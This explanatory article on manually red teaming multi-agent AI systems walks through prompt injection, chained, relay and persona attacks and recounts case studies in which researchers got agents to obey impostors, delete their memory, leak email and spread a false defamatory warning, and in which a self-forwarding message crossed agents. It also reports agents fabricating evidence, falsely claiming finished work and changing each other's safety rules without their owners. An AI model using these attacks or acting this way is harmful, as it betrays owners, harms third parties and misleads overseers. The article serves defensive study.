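# Manual red teaming of multi-agent AI systems: chained attacks, persona manipulation and relay attacks

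## What manual red teaming of a multi-agent system is

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find out how it fails. The name comes from war games. In the tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia's own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, with teams that attacked classified systems to assess their security. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces this history up to the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

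In manual red teaming, people choose each step of the attack, with or without software to help them. Most manual red teaming of AI has targeted a single model. A multi-agent system consists of two or more language models that exchange messages, hand each other tasks and can act on the world. Even if each model behaves acceptably when a tester questions it alone, the system may fail because of what one model accepts from another.

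### A small example system

An agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as an email account, a database or a wallet. The model only produces text. Software around it reads that text, runs any tool call it contains, puts the result into the model's next prompt, and repeats this until the task ends. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides this loop into eight stages, from parsing the request through planning and acting to a final check of the output. It places the persistent parts outside the loop: the memory, the interface to the tools and, where there are several agents, the channel that carries messages between them.

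Suppose a furniture shop runs three agents. The intake agent reads email from outside, works out what each sender wants and assigns the work. The records agent can search and change the customer data. The payments agent can issue refunds and pay suppliers. The shop is their principal, meaning the person or organisation an agent acts for. A customer who writes in is not a principal, even if the agents answer them. The records agent also keeps notes from day to day as its memory, so a false sentence that gets into the notes on Monday can affect a decision on Thursday.

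The intake agent is an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others. This arrangement is common. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its Research system with a lead agent that delegates to specialised subagents working in parallel. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found that a similar design, in which one agent plans and others execute, was the most frequent multi-agent design.

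A refund in this shop takes several hops, where a hop is a message or task passing from one agent to the next. The intake agent checks with the records agent that the order exists, then instructs the payments agent to refund £80. The payments agent receives only that short instruction, not the customer's email.

Dividing the work like this also has a security purpose. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its guide to attacks on machine learning, mentions using several models with different permissions as one way to limit the damage when an attacker gets control of a model that reads untrusted text. For example, an email that corrupts the intake agent cannot directly move money if that agent has no permission to do so. Much of the red team's work in a multi-agent system is testing whether that separation holds once the agents communicate. When it fails, the cause can be hard to find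 because, as Shahriar and colleagues put it, spreading the loop over several agents makes the overall behaviour harder to trace to any single component.

### Prompt injection

Many attacks on agents start with text that an agent is given to work on but follows as an instruction. This has been called prompt injection since 2022. NIST distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's own user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text in something the system will read, such as a web page, a document or an email, and the victim is often the user. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, notes that the planted text can be invisible to people as long as the model can parse it.

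In the furniture shop, an employee who tries to talk the records agent out of its privacy rules is attempting direct injection, while a supplier who hides an instruction in a PDF invoice is attempting indirect injection. Mail from the public is slightly harder to classify, because the sender is a stranger but also the closest thing the agent answering it has to a user. Once the sender's words reach the payments agent, they are clearly third-party text. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) treats indirect injection as a central problem in the red teaming of agents, partly because agents keep reading outside content while they work.

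*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a developer can't simply tell a language model which text is data. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database engine can never run the data as a command. A language model has no place for such a barrier. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all form one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a tool to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the tool to approve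 it. The tool may well do so.

Developers can train models to prioritise genuine instructions, mark untrusted passages as data, or run detectors over incoming text. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He thinks the problem will probably never be completely fixed. This is an expert's judgement about future research and could be wrong, but the practical advice doesn't depend on it. NIST makes no such prediction, and it also suggests that designers assume injection can succeed wherever a model receives untrusted input.

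The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into using them on their behalf. It follows that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing, a rule of thumb that David C credits to an online exchange between two developers. Under this rule, an agent that reads strangers' email should have no privileged tools.

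The furniture shop follows this rule literally, since its intake agent has no payment tool. But the intake agent can send requests to a payments agent, which carries them out. To meet the rule's purpose, the payments agent would have to drop its own privileges whenever a task began with a stranger, and a one-line refund request doesn't include where the task began.

### Chains, relays and false identities

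A chained attack is a sequence of steps that each look minor or harmless alone but together cause harm. Suppose someone writes to the shop to correct the email address on a customer's account, and the records agent makes the change. From the new address, the same person asks for a copy of the last order. A few days later he reports that the chair arrived broken and asks for the refund to go to a different card. Each request is routine, and a reviewer would probably approve any one of them alone. NIST describes an earlier attack of this kind on single models, called Crescendo, in which the attacker leads a model through a series of seemingly benign prompts until it produces what it would have refused at the start. Crescendo takes place within one conversation, whereas the requests to the shop go to different agents on different days, and perhaps no agent ever receives all of them.

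In a relay attack, an intermediary agent carries the attacker's request to a target that sees only the intermediary. For example, an outsider wants the payments agent to pay a bogus invoice but has no way to contact that agent. He sends the invoice to the intake agent, which files it as a supplier matter and passes it on as a task. The payments agent receives the task from an agent that regularly sends it requests, and it pays the invoice.

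"Relay attack" has an older and narrower meaning in network security, where the attacker passes messages between two devices so that they appear closer together than they are. In *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (2011), Francillon, Danev and Capkun held one antenna near a car's door handle and another near the owner's key, and carried the car's radio signal from the first to the second. The key answered and the car opened, and it could then be started the same way, with the key up to 50 metres away. They tested ten models from eight manufacturers. Strong encryption did not prevent the attack, because the relay passed the signal on without reading or changing it. The car checked that it could communicate with the right key, and its designers had taken this as proof that the key was nearby.

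An intermediate agent is a much less faithful relay than an antenna because it interprets what it receives and usually rewrites it. But the receiver makes a similar mistake. The payments agent can verify that a message came from the intake agent, and it treats this as evidence that the shop wants the payment. Digital signatures on the messages between agents would not help, for much the same reason that encryption did not help the cars. The signature would be genuine, but it would prove only that the intake agent sent the request, not who had asked for it.

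Persona manipulation means gaining compliance through a false identity, either the attacker's or the agent's. The attacker may pose as someone else, for instance by writing to the intake agent as the shop's finance director and demanding an urgent payment. Or the attacker may give the agent a false role, for instance by convincing the records agent that it is running in a test environment where the customers are invented and its privacy rules serve no purpose. NIST lists this second kind of role-play among the manual methods of jailbreaking, which means getting around the restrictions on a model's output.

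The two kinds of persona manipulation need different fixes. A check outside the conversation, such as a call to the real finance director, stops the impostor whichever model the shop uses. It doesn't help with the invented test environment, where the agent has dropped its own rules without anyone impersonating anyone. If a report records only "persona manipulation", the owner can't tell which problem to fix.

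One attack can belong to all of these types. The email from the false finance director becomes a relay attack when the intake agent forwards the demand, and it is part of a chained attack if the attacker used an earlier, innocent-looking email to find out which supplier the shop was about to pay.

### How a program attacks and how a person does

An automated probe is an attack that a program generates or replays and then scores, usually in large numbers. The simplest programs send the messages on a fixed list one at a time and score each response. More capable ones use three models, which NIST calls the attacker, the target and the judge. The attacker writes a message, the judge rates what the target did with it, and the attacker uses the rating to write a better message, with no person involved. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* mentions two well-known versions: PAIR, which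 keeps refining its prompts against the target, and Tree of Attacks, which explores several lines of attack as branches of a tree.

The result is an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that reached their goal or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. The two can differ widely. For example, if one of twenty attempts at a single scenario succeeds, the rate is 5% by attempts and 100% by scenarios.

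Before such a program can be run against the furniture shop, someone has to decide where it sends messages and what counts as success. Suppose the messages go to the intake mailbox, and success means a payment to an account the shop doesn't recognize. If one of the probes makes the records agent send out another customer's home address, the judge marks the attempt as a failure because no money has moved, and the loop continues. A wider scoring rule would catch the leak, but only if someone thought to include leaks before the run.

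A human tester also starts a session with a goal, but she can drop it. She might send the shop an ordinary complaint to see how it answers, and notice that the reply includes an internal ticket number and mentions an approval from accounts. That suggests there is a second agent behind the first, which may accept approvals as plain text. She changes her plan and uses her next message to test this guess. If the owner has given her the logs, she can also trace the message from agent to agent and see which one let it pass.

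This freedom has drawbacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that manual work can uncover high-value failures, but describes it as expensive, hard to reproduce and difficult to scale across model versions and types of threat. These criticisms support the automated alternative that the paper presents. The one about reproducibility is hard to dispute, because the tester's route depended on what she happened to notice, and the same message may get a different answer tomorrow.

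In practice, red teams mix manual and automated methods. NIST places broad automated assessment alongside targeted expert red teaming and bug bounties. Techniques also move between the two. Crescendo began as a manual attack, and its inventors then had a language model write the prompts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes automated attackers that derive each new probe from the target's last response, and predicts that they will converge on agents with planning and memory. Such an attacker does part of what the woman with the ticket number did. Manual and automated work still differ in whether a person or a program chooses the next step, and in a mixed session that can change from one message to the next.

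### The claim about people and probes

Many red teamers hold that people find failures in multi-agent systems that automated probes miss. Majumdar and colleagues make a version of this argument. They think current practice concentrates on single models and neglects the systems around them, and they cite Microsoft's experience with 100 generative AI products in support. They want red teams to go beyond "static, single-turn automated testing" and look for weaknesses that emerge only when agents coordinate. They offer no measurements to support this, and they don't claim that only people could look for these weaknesses. They also name better automation as a critical challenge for their own proposal.

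Some support comes from people who build or survey automated tools. *T-MAP* (2026) observes that even automated methods designed to find many different attacks work mainly on text exchanges, leaving failures that span several tool calls largely unexplored. Shahriar and colleagues report that researchers have built many benchmarks for attacks through the user's query or a tool's response, but few for attacks through messages between agents. Both observations concern where researchers have aimed their programs so far, and *T-MAP* is itself an automated search built to fill the gap it describes.

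The claim can be true in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, today's probes miss these failures because hardly anyone has aimed them at the right place. That is a reason to employ people now, but it may not last long. In the strong sense, a program would miss the failures even with the same access and a fair amount of time, which would be a reason to keep employing people as the tools improve.

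When testers break a system that nobody has probed automatically, the result shows that people can find the failure, but not whether a program would have missed it. Deciding between the two versions of the claim requires people and a program to attack the same target with the same access and the same definition of success. The choice of program also matters a great deal. A program that sends a fixed list of single messages will miss the fraud with the broken chair, because it never sends the second email. If an automated attacker that keeps a memory and can write to the shop for a week also missed it, that would be much better evidence for the strong version.

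## Twenty researchers test six agents in a live laboratory

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that ran around the clock in a laboratory, with email accounts, long-term memory and access to a computer's command line. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases from this exercise and another five, most of which were failed attacks. The study did not run an automated attacker against the same agents, but it records step by step how several of the researchers got past an agent's refusal.

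### The agents and their owners

All six agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into a personal assistant by connecting it to messaging apps, files, scheduled jobs and other tools. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared a server on Discord, a group-chat service. Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second Discord server. Each agent had an owner, who set it up, controlled its permissions and was its principal. Chris owned Ash, for example, and Andy owned Doug and Mira. Everyone else who wrote to an agent was a non-owner.

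OpenClaw stores an agent's instructions in plain text files that describe its personality, owner, tools and what it should remember. The software puts the contents of these files into the model's prompt. The agent can edit all of them, including its operating instructions. Its owner can therefore teach it new habits by talking to it, and so can anyone else who persuades it to rewrite a file.

People started most of the agents' actions, and in some of the attacks a researcher had to remind the agent before it did any harm. OpenClaw can wake an agent for a routine check, by default every 30 minutes, or run a job at a set time. But scheduled jobs often failed until an upgrade on 10 February, and the agents rarely created any unless an owner told them to.

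Shapira and colleagues also did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. By their account, these emphasise that the agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should have no direct access to channels such as Discord. Twenty people had that access in the laboratory. The researchers also changed the default settings to give the agents unrestricted use of the command line, with administrator rights in some cases, and placed no limits on their tools. They call the result a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system".

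The wide permissions made the damage worse, but they don't explain why an agent would mistake a stranger for its owner. The open channels matter more for that, because a stranger has to be able to write to an agent to impersonate anyone to it. The results therefore apply most directly to agents that have to accept messages from outsiders, like the furniture shop's intake agent. The laboratory also did not introduce all of the agents' broad access. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), a separate analysis of OpenClaw's design as of February 2026, describes far-reaching access to the host computer as part of the software. It describes OpenClaw as highly representative of current agents, because commercial products often imitate or copy influential open-source projects.

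### A search for counterexamples

The researchers first gave the agents the names of laboratory members and told them to find the addresses and send a greeting. After that, anyone in the laboratory, and any interested collaborator, could try to break the agents, with no fixed list of attacks or set number of attempts.

Shapira and colleagues borrow the logic of penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a computer system. One counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, whereas showing that it is robust takes a great deal of evidence. They looked for counterexamples and say they did not try to estimate failure rates. They count at least ten significant security breaches.

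The researchers' cases don't provide a reliable attack success rate, because the researchers chose which cases to write up and acknowledge that they didn't document every failed attempt. Most of the dramatic failures also come from one agent, Ash, running on one model. The study can show that a failure is possible and which steps lead to it, but not how often an owner should expect it.

The researchers had an advantage over a tester who sees only an agent's replies, because the owners could check what had really happened. In one case Natalie Shapira, the study's first author, told Ash a fictional password and later pressed it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting its entire local email setup. After she approved this twice, Ash did the reset and reported that the secret was gone. Chris looked in the mailbox on the email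 provider's website and found the message still there. A judge that scored only the conversation would have recorded a successful deletion.

### An impostor opens a second channel

A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious and said that such matters should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Every Discord account also has a permanent ID, and Ash noticed that this one didn't match Chris's and refused again.

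Still using the false name, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash. The earlier conversation did not carry over, so Ash's prompt no longer contained its refusals or the reasons for them. Ash accepted the researcher as Chris based on the display name and the tone of the messages, without checking further. On the researcher's instructions, Ash agreed to shut down and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of past interactions. The researcher also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access.

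Ash seems to have refused in the first channel only because it noticed one account appearing under two names in the same conversation, without otherwise checking the user's identity. In the new channel, it saw only one name and had nothing to compare it with. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions so that it can make the comparison in every channel. They consider this a partial remedy for Discord alone, because an agent that works across many platforms may not have a stable ID to rely on.

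Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one of them found this route. If they had stopped earlier, they would have recorded that the agent resisted impersonation. A program could easily change a name and open a channel, the two steps that worked. But someone would first have to suspect that the agent's caution depended on the conversation it was in, and then write the program to start a new one.

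Another researcher showed that an attacker can also choose which past conversation to show an agent. One night he complained to Ash in a public channel that it had mishandled his emails, and Ash apologised several times. The next morning he continued in a private channel, where Ash told him it had no memory of the exchange because it kept only what was in its memory files. He pasted in the transcript, and Ash apologised again. Then he said the email trouble was making him late. He asked for a list of his own messages, then mentioned related ones from colleagues, and finally asked for everything since the previous day. Ash returned a file of 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash gave him the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

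This is a chained attack, with each request only slightly larger than the one before. A similar sequence worked on Jarvis, whose mailbox the researchers had stocked with invented personal data. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number in an email, so it would have passed a test that made only that request. But when a non-owner asked for a list of recent emails and then for their full contents, Jarvis returned the number and bank details unredacted.

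On 19 February, after the two-week period ended, Shapira reused the trick with the second channel. Posing as Chris, she told Ash about a made-up emergency in which a named man was threatening Chris and all Jews. She told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to get other agents to write about the man on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ash sent the message to its whole mailing list and beyond, but couldn't publish its own Moltbook post because its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. In their heading for the session log, the researchers put the number of agents contacted at 52 or more. Within minutes, study participants were writing to Shapira to ask about the message.

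At that point the impersonation had become a relay attack. The recipients got a warning from Ash, an agent that many of them had dealt with for weeks, and had no contact with the false Chris. If several agents had passed the warning on, a reader might also have mistaken one false report for several independent ones, a problem shown in Microsoft's test of a much larger network.

### Pressure by guilt

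An attacker doesn't always need a false identity. Ash had named six researchers without their consent in a published document about its first week of emailing people. One of them, Alex, confronted Ash in a public channel and said he was upset about the breach of his privacy. The complaint was justified. Ash apologised and offered to redact his name or take down the list.

Alex rejected this offer and every later one. Ash showed him the document, then removed the researchers' names, addresses and research descriptions from its memory files. When he demanded to see the main memory file, Ash showed him its changes but refused to show him the whole file. It offered to delete the file, then withdrew the offer as disproportionate, and Alex accused it of lying. Finally he told it to leave the server. Ash agreed, although only an administrator could remove it, and Alex treated its continued presence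 as further harm.

A second researcher added to the pressure by catching Ash in an apparent contradiction. Ash had said that the record of Alex was gone, but in a private conversation it acknowledged knowing him. Ash had removed the names from its files, but the text of the current conversation was still in its prompt. It explained this accurately, but the explanation sounded like an excuse.

This harmed the other users. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, and it refused requests from people who had no part in the dispute. Yet it had no way to block incoming messages, so it replied again whenever someone new addressed it. Throughout, it refused to delete its entire memory file in exchange for forgiveness, even when another agent argued for this. After more than an hour, Chris told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it could throw out anyone who wanted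 it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the model's training is to blame because it rewards helpfulness and attention to people's distress, but they didn't test this hypothesis. The transcript shows more clearly that Ash kept looking for a remedy Alex would accept, and Alex never had to accept one. As in other chained attacks, a reviewer can't learn much from any single demand, because someone whose privacy an agent has really violated might also ask to see the document or have their name removed. Chris could end the sequence with one message because he had authority that Alex lacked.

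### A constitution that a stranger could edit

The most elaborate attack began when Negev, a researcher who was not Ash's owner, suggested that they draft a constitution together for managing Ash's Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, a site for sharing code and text, where Negev could change its instructions to Ash at any time.

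Negev then added holidays to the constitution, days on which agents had to behave in a particular way. A harmless one had Ash talk like a pirate or a film trailer to certain users. Another allowed it to send professional emails on request without asking permission. On a third, the "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Shapira and colleagues think the holidays aroused less suspicion than plain rules would have. That is plausible, but they report no comparison between the two.

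When Negev asked Ash to read the constitution and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. Negev then reworded the passage, sometimes using what Ash had said in its refusal, and asked again. Ash eventually complied in every case. The attack success rate was therefore roughly 50% by attempt and 100% by scenario. The two rates differ entirely because Negev adapted after refusals, which is an important difference between people and simple probes.

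The interactive web version of the report describes the refusals. In the version of 23 February, Shapira and colleagues write that Ash "readily complied" and do not mention any refusals. The web version, which appears to be the later one, describes an agent that often recognised a harmful instruction and then accepted the same instruction in different words. For defenders, this is worse than ready compliance in one respect, because a test that used only one wording could easily have missed the vulnerability.

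Once it complied, Ash sent Flux manipulative emails meant to make it shut down. Negev also added a table of banned members to the constitution, with invented reasons such as violence, and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed people from the server, including Shapira. When other agents, including Jarvis, asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained what the document was for, although neither Negev nor the text had told it to.

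Shapira and colleagues see this last step as extending the attacker's control to a second agent. Their evidence shows that the attack reached other agents, but not whether it would have controlled them. Jarvis received a document that Negev could edit, but the paper doesn't describe Jarvis celebrating any of the holidays. It also describes the emails to Flux as attempts and reports no shutdown.

The weak point was that Ash's memory file held only a link to the constitution, so Negev could edit the document without changing the file. If Chris had inspected the constitution on the day Ash saved the link, he might have found reasonable rules for a chat server. If he had checked the memory file later, he would have seen the same link. Saving a copy of the text would have been safer, because Negev could not have altered it afterwards.

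Shapira and colleagues think both this case and the false Chris exploit the problem David C describes, that a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data. They expect the problem to persist even with an authentication layer. This is convincing for the constitution, because that attack didn't depend on a false name and an identity check wouldn't have detected it. It is less convincing for the false Chris, because ordinary software that checked the account's ID against a stored one before the message reached the model would have stopped that attack.

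### Two agents told to keep replying

The researchers also tested whether a non-owner could trap agents in an endless exchange. The idea came from a false alarm, when two agents seemed unable to stop answering each other and their owner panicked and took Flux down. A user had actually been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then made four increasingly ambitious attempts to produce a real loop.

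First, a non-owner asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, found them stable and stopped. The next request was to write the time of each check into a file and watch that same file, so that every check would create a new change. Ash handed the job to two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

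In the third attempt, Ash and Flux compared notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages in the shared channel for those of a second copy of itself, and started posting its source code publicly to compare the two. Ash worked out what was happening but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation. This failure could hardly occur in a single-agent test, because it arose from how messages looked in a channel that several agents shared.

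In the last attempt, the non-owner told Ash and Flux to act as relays, but each agent only had to answer the other's messages and add a question, so this was not a relay attack. They exchanged messages for about an hour on 8 February, moved on from the opening question and designed a protocol for coordinating agents. They then stopped the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going.

The February version says the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The later web version says it lasted an hour and that the agents ended it themselves. On that account, the exchange wasted a modest amount of the owner's resources. The background scripts are probably the more serious result, because a short request from a stranger left processes running on the owner's machine, and the agent reported the task as done. Doug and Mira, the agents on Claude Opus 4.6, had a related weakness.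 They kept a growing memory file for Shapira at her request, and ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each were enough to disable the mail server. Neither agent warned the owner about the growing load.

### Attacks that the agents refused

Sam, another researcher, tried to use an agent to infect others. He wrote a fake system update for the agent to publish on Moltbook, with harmful instructions encoded as a string of letters and digits. Agents that decoded and followed them would have sent their identifiers to an outside email address and spread a false report of data loss. The agent decoded the text, identified it as an attempt to extract data, and refused to publish it. Sam then put similar instructions into a picture of a note on a corkboard. The agent read the note and refused again.

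He then typed fake settings commands to switch off the safety filters. When that failed, he combined fake administrator tags with a cartoon-style role-play. The agent called the tags "words in angle brackets" with no connection to real privileges. It refused more than 14 variations of the tags and role-play.

Automated probe collections contain this sort of attack. Encoded text, instructions in images and false system messages are easy to generate in bulk and easy to score. Together with Ash's acceptance of the constitution, the result could be taken to show that agents have learnt to resist the standard probes but remain vulnerable to patient people. Shapira and colleagues lean towards this view when they suggest that low-effort social attacks may be a more immediate threat than technical jailbreaks.

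But this comparison is uncontrolled. Nobody ran a probe library against the agents, and a person also carried out the attacks that were refused. The goals differed too. With the fake settings, for instance, Sam asked how to start a car without its key, a request models often refuse for reasons unrelated to the agents around them. Negev asked for things that could pass as part of running a chat server. A fair test would have pursued the same goal through both fake tags and the constitution, on the same agent and with equal time for rewording.

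Social attacks failed as well. Shapira asked an agent to send her an email with a forged sender address, presenting the request as a challenge to its technical skill. The agent refused because forged senders are the basis of phishing, and it kept refusing when assured that the exercise was harmless. Jarvis, which had handed over the emails with the bank details, would not alter them. The same researcher told it that an account number was wrong and should be corrected directly in the mail server's storage, which the agent could reach. Despite several rounds of persuasion, Jarvis insisted on using only the normal email interface. The agent, the person and the mailbox were the same as before, so the difference probably lay in the request. Reading out an email may have seemed more like ordinary assistance than editing stored records.

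The attempt to impersonate Andy is harder to judge. A researcher, Gabriele, emailed Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be Andy. He said an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts and told the agents to stop listening to the impostor. Both agents identified the message as social engineering, meaning an attempt to manipulate them rather than break in by technical means. They asked for confirmation on Discord, one of the accounts Gabriele had said was compromised, and Andy replied there that he was still their creator. The agents also compared notes and congratulated each other on catching the attack.

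The two agents had reached the right answer, but they would have reached the same one if someone had stolen Andy's Discord account, because the thief would have confirmed that he was Andy in the same way. The agents' agreement added little, because both relied on that account. When Gabriele offered other proof, such as a photograph, Doug objected that this would let him "define what counts as proof". The objection is sound, but by the same reasoning Doug would also reject the real Andy if he ever lost his accounts. Shapira and colleagues remark in a note that a human user with little security awareness might behave in much the same way.

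This case can't be compared directly with the impersonation of Chris. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The impostor who targeted Ash used a matching display name in a Discord channel with no history, while the one who targeted Doug and Mira wrote from an unfamiliar email address and asked them to distrust an established contact. Either the models or the methods could explain why one attack worked and the other failed. To find out, a red team would have to try the new private channel on Doug and Mira, and Gabriele's email on Ash.

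### One agent warns another

Shapira wrote to Doug and Mira separately and made a simpler request, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira did it, even though they had the same owner and the same underlying model. A single attempt can therefore establish little about a model's behaviour.

Later, Andy reminded both agents to check their emails and deal with the replies. Each agent posted a summary of its recent work in a shared Discord channel and read the other's. Doug pointed out that Shapira was following the same pattern with both of them. She began with a conversation about research, then asked to see lists of files, and then asked them to move files. Each step had looked harmless to Mira. Doug called the pattern an attempt to probe their systems, and after some discussion Mira announced that it would no longer comply with such requests from Shapira.

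No researcher had asked for this exchange. The summaries put Shapira's requests to both agents in one place, which suggests a defence against chained attacks that agents working separately don't have. An agent or person who read the logs of the furniture shop's three agents together could defend against the fraud with the broken chair in the same way.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the new policy in Mira's memory files and found no lasting entry, so it is unclear how long Mira would have followed it. An OpenClaw agent remembers only what it writes to its files, so Mira might have moved the next file as readily as the first. The researchers also question whether agents should be able to change each other's safety policies without telling the owner.

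Shapira got the idea for the defamatory message about the named man from the same habit of sharing warnings. In both cases an agent passed on a judgement about a person, and other agents or people had to decide whether to rely on it. Doug based its warning on messages it had received itself, while Ash relied only on the word of someone who called herself Chris.

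## Microsoft's test of a network of more than 100 agents

Ash's false warning about the named man came from one agent, so readers could ask it where it had heard the story. A claim is harder to trace when dozens of agents repeat it to one another. *Red-teaming a network of agents*, a Microsoft Research blog post of 30 April 2026, describes four attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents each acted for a person.

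The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, with different instructions and memories. They posted in a public forum, sent each other direct messages, scheduled meetings, traded in a marketplace and had access to their principals' wallets. A timer woke each agent every few minutes, so an agent could read a message and act on it while its principal was asleep. In Shapira and colleagues' laboratory, by contrast, people had started most of the agents' actions.

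The platform had some basic protections. Agents voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to certain tools. The platform also imposed a 30-minute delay between posts and limited tool use. By the time of the test, the agents had spent weeks talking to one another and building reputations.

### A message that forwards itself

The attacker, whom Microsoft Research calls Alice, sent one agent a message describing a game. Each player had to look up its principal's private wallet data, send it back, choose another agent from the platform's directory and pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group followed the instructions, with no further action from Alice. The message returned to the first agent after six hops and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. Their principals paid for more than 100 model calls,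 and agents that had used up their allowed actions on the game may have had none left for real work.

Ordinary computer worms copy themselves by exploiting software bugs, but this message could spread without any because the agents followed instructions from their peers and could write to anyone in the directory.

Microsoft Research stresses that each of the six agents chose the next target itself. But if each had picked at random among the other five, the message would have reached all six without a repeat only about 4% of the time. Perhaps the agents could see who had already played, or the researchers arranged the group so that the message was likely to travel in a ring. The post doesn't explain how these six became the test group, so it's hard to judge how far the message would have spread among the other agents on the platform.

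*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up post by some of the same researchers, reports that single messages propagated through more than 100 agents. The original account describes spread to six agents, with more than 100 model calls, on a platform of more than 100 agents. The later figure therefore looks like a mix-up, and six is the safer number to use.

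Neither post gives a success rate for this kind of attack, but *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a related one on OpenClaw, the software that Ash and the other laboratory agents used. The attack is a self-copying message that also writes itself into an agent's standing instructions, so that it survives a restart. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on five models. The rate rose to 82% when the attack spread through add-on packages that infected agents recommended to others. (Microsoft Research cites the paper by its earlier title, *ClawWorm*.)

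The chains in that study ran for up to five hops and tended to fade, mainly because the models changed the text as they passed it on. Microsoft's message may have lasted longer because its instructions were short and easy to restate, though neither study tested this. Zhang and colleagues also found that OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the system, stopped their attack completely. The controls that could break the cycle were off in every deployment they observed.

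### A smear through a trusted agent

In the second attack, Alice set out to ruin another agent's reputation without posting anything herself. She got a well-regarded agent to publish a false warning that the target was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and add supporting comments. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments by the agent that had posted the warning. Other agents invented evidence, for example that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes.

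The principal of the agent that posted the warning had neither written nor approved it, and nothing in the thread linked it to Alice. Votes affected reputation scores, and agents with low scores lost some of their tools, so a smear could in principle disable its target. Microsoft Research doesn't report that this happened.

The number of comments is weaker evidence of the accusation's effect than it seems, because agents send many messages anyway. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two honest agents arrange a single meeting between a student and a professor. When both ran on GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of 162 messages, largely because they kept thanking each other after the booking. It's impossible to know how many of the 299 comments the accusation itself provoked without comment counts for a popular thread on a harmless subject.

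The invented evidence is more worrying, because an agent that joined the thread late would have found what looked like several witnesses, although every accusation came from one false claim. Some of the early corroboration came from Alice's nudges, so it is unclear how much of the evidence the agents made up unprompted.

### Three auditors who vouched for one another

In a Sybil attack, a single party poses as many. Alice registered three agents under official-sounding names, which required only the normal sign-up. Each agent wrote to the same victim in its own words about an audit that didn't exist, and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it. Alice controlled all three, so a victim that checked with the other two got no independent confirmation.

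Microsoft Research reports that "many agents complied" but doesn't say how many. One replied with a report on five agents it had exchanged private messages with, including a summary of each conversation. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed its earlier interactions. A third ran a function that added Alice's text to its system prompt, the standing instructions it would read before every later task. One agent claimed it had already completed the verification, but the logs contained no sign of it.

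The agent that reported on its five contacts had received all three auditors' messages within eight seconds, which might have made a person suspicious. An agent that wakes every few minutes probably finds such messages waiting together and may have no reason to compare their times.

These victims were more careful than Ash, which accepted the false Chris without checking further. But their check had the same flaw as Doug and Mira's check of Andy's identity, which relied on an account that might have been stolen. Some agents on Microsoft's platform saw the problem, and one refused, saying that "a chorus is not a credential".

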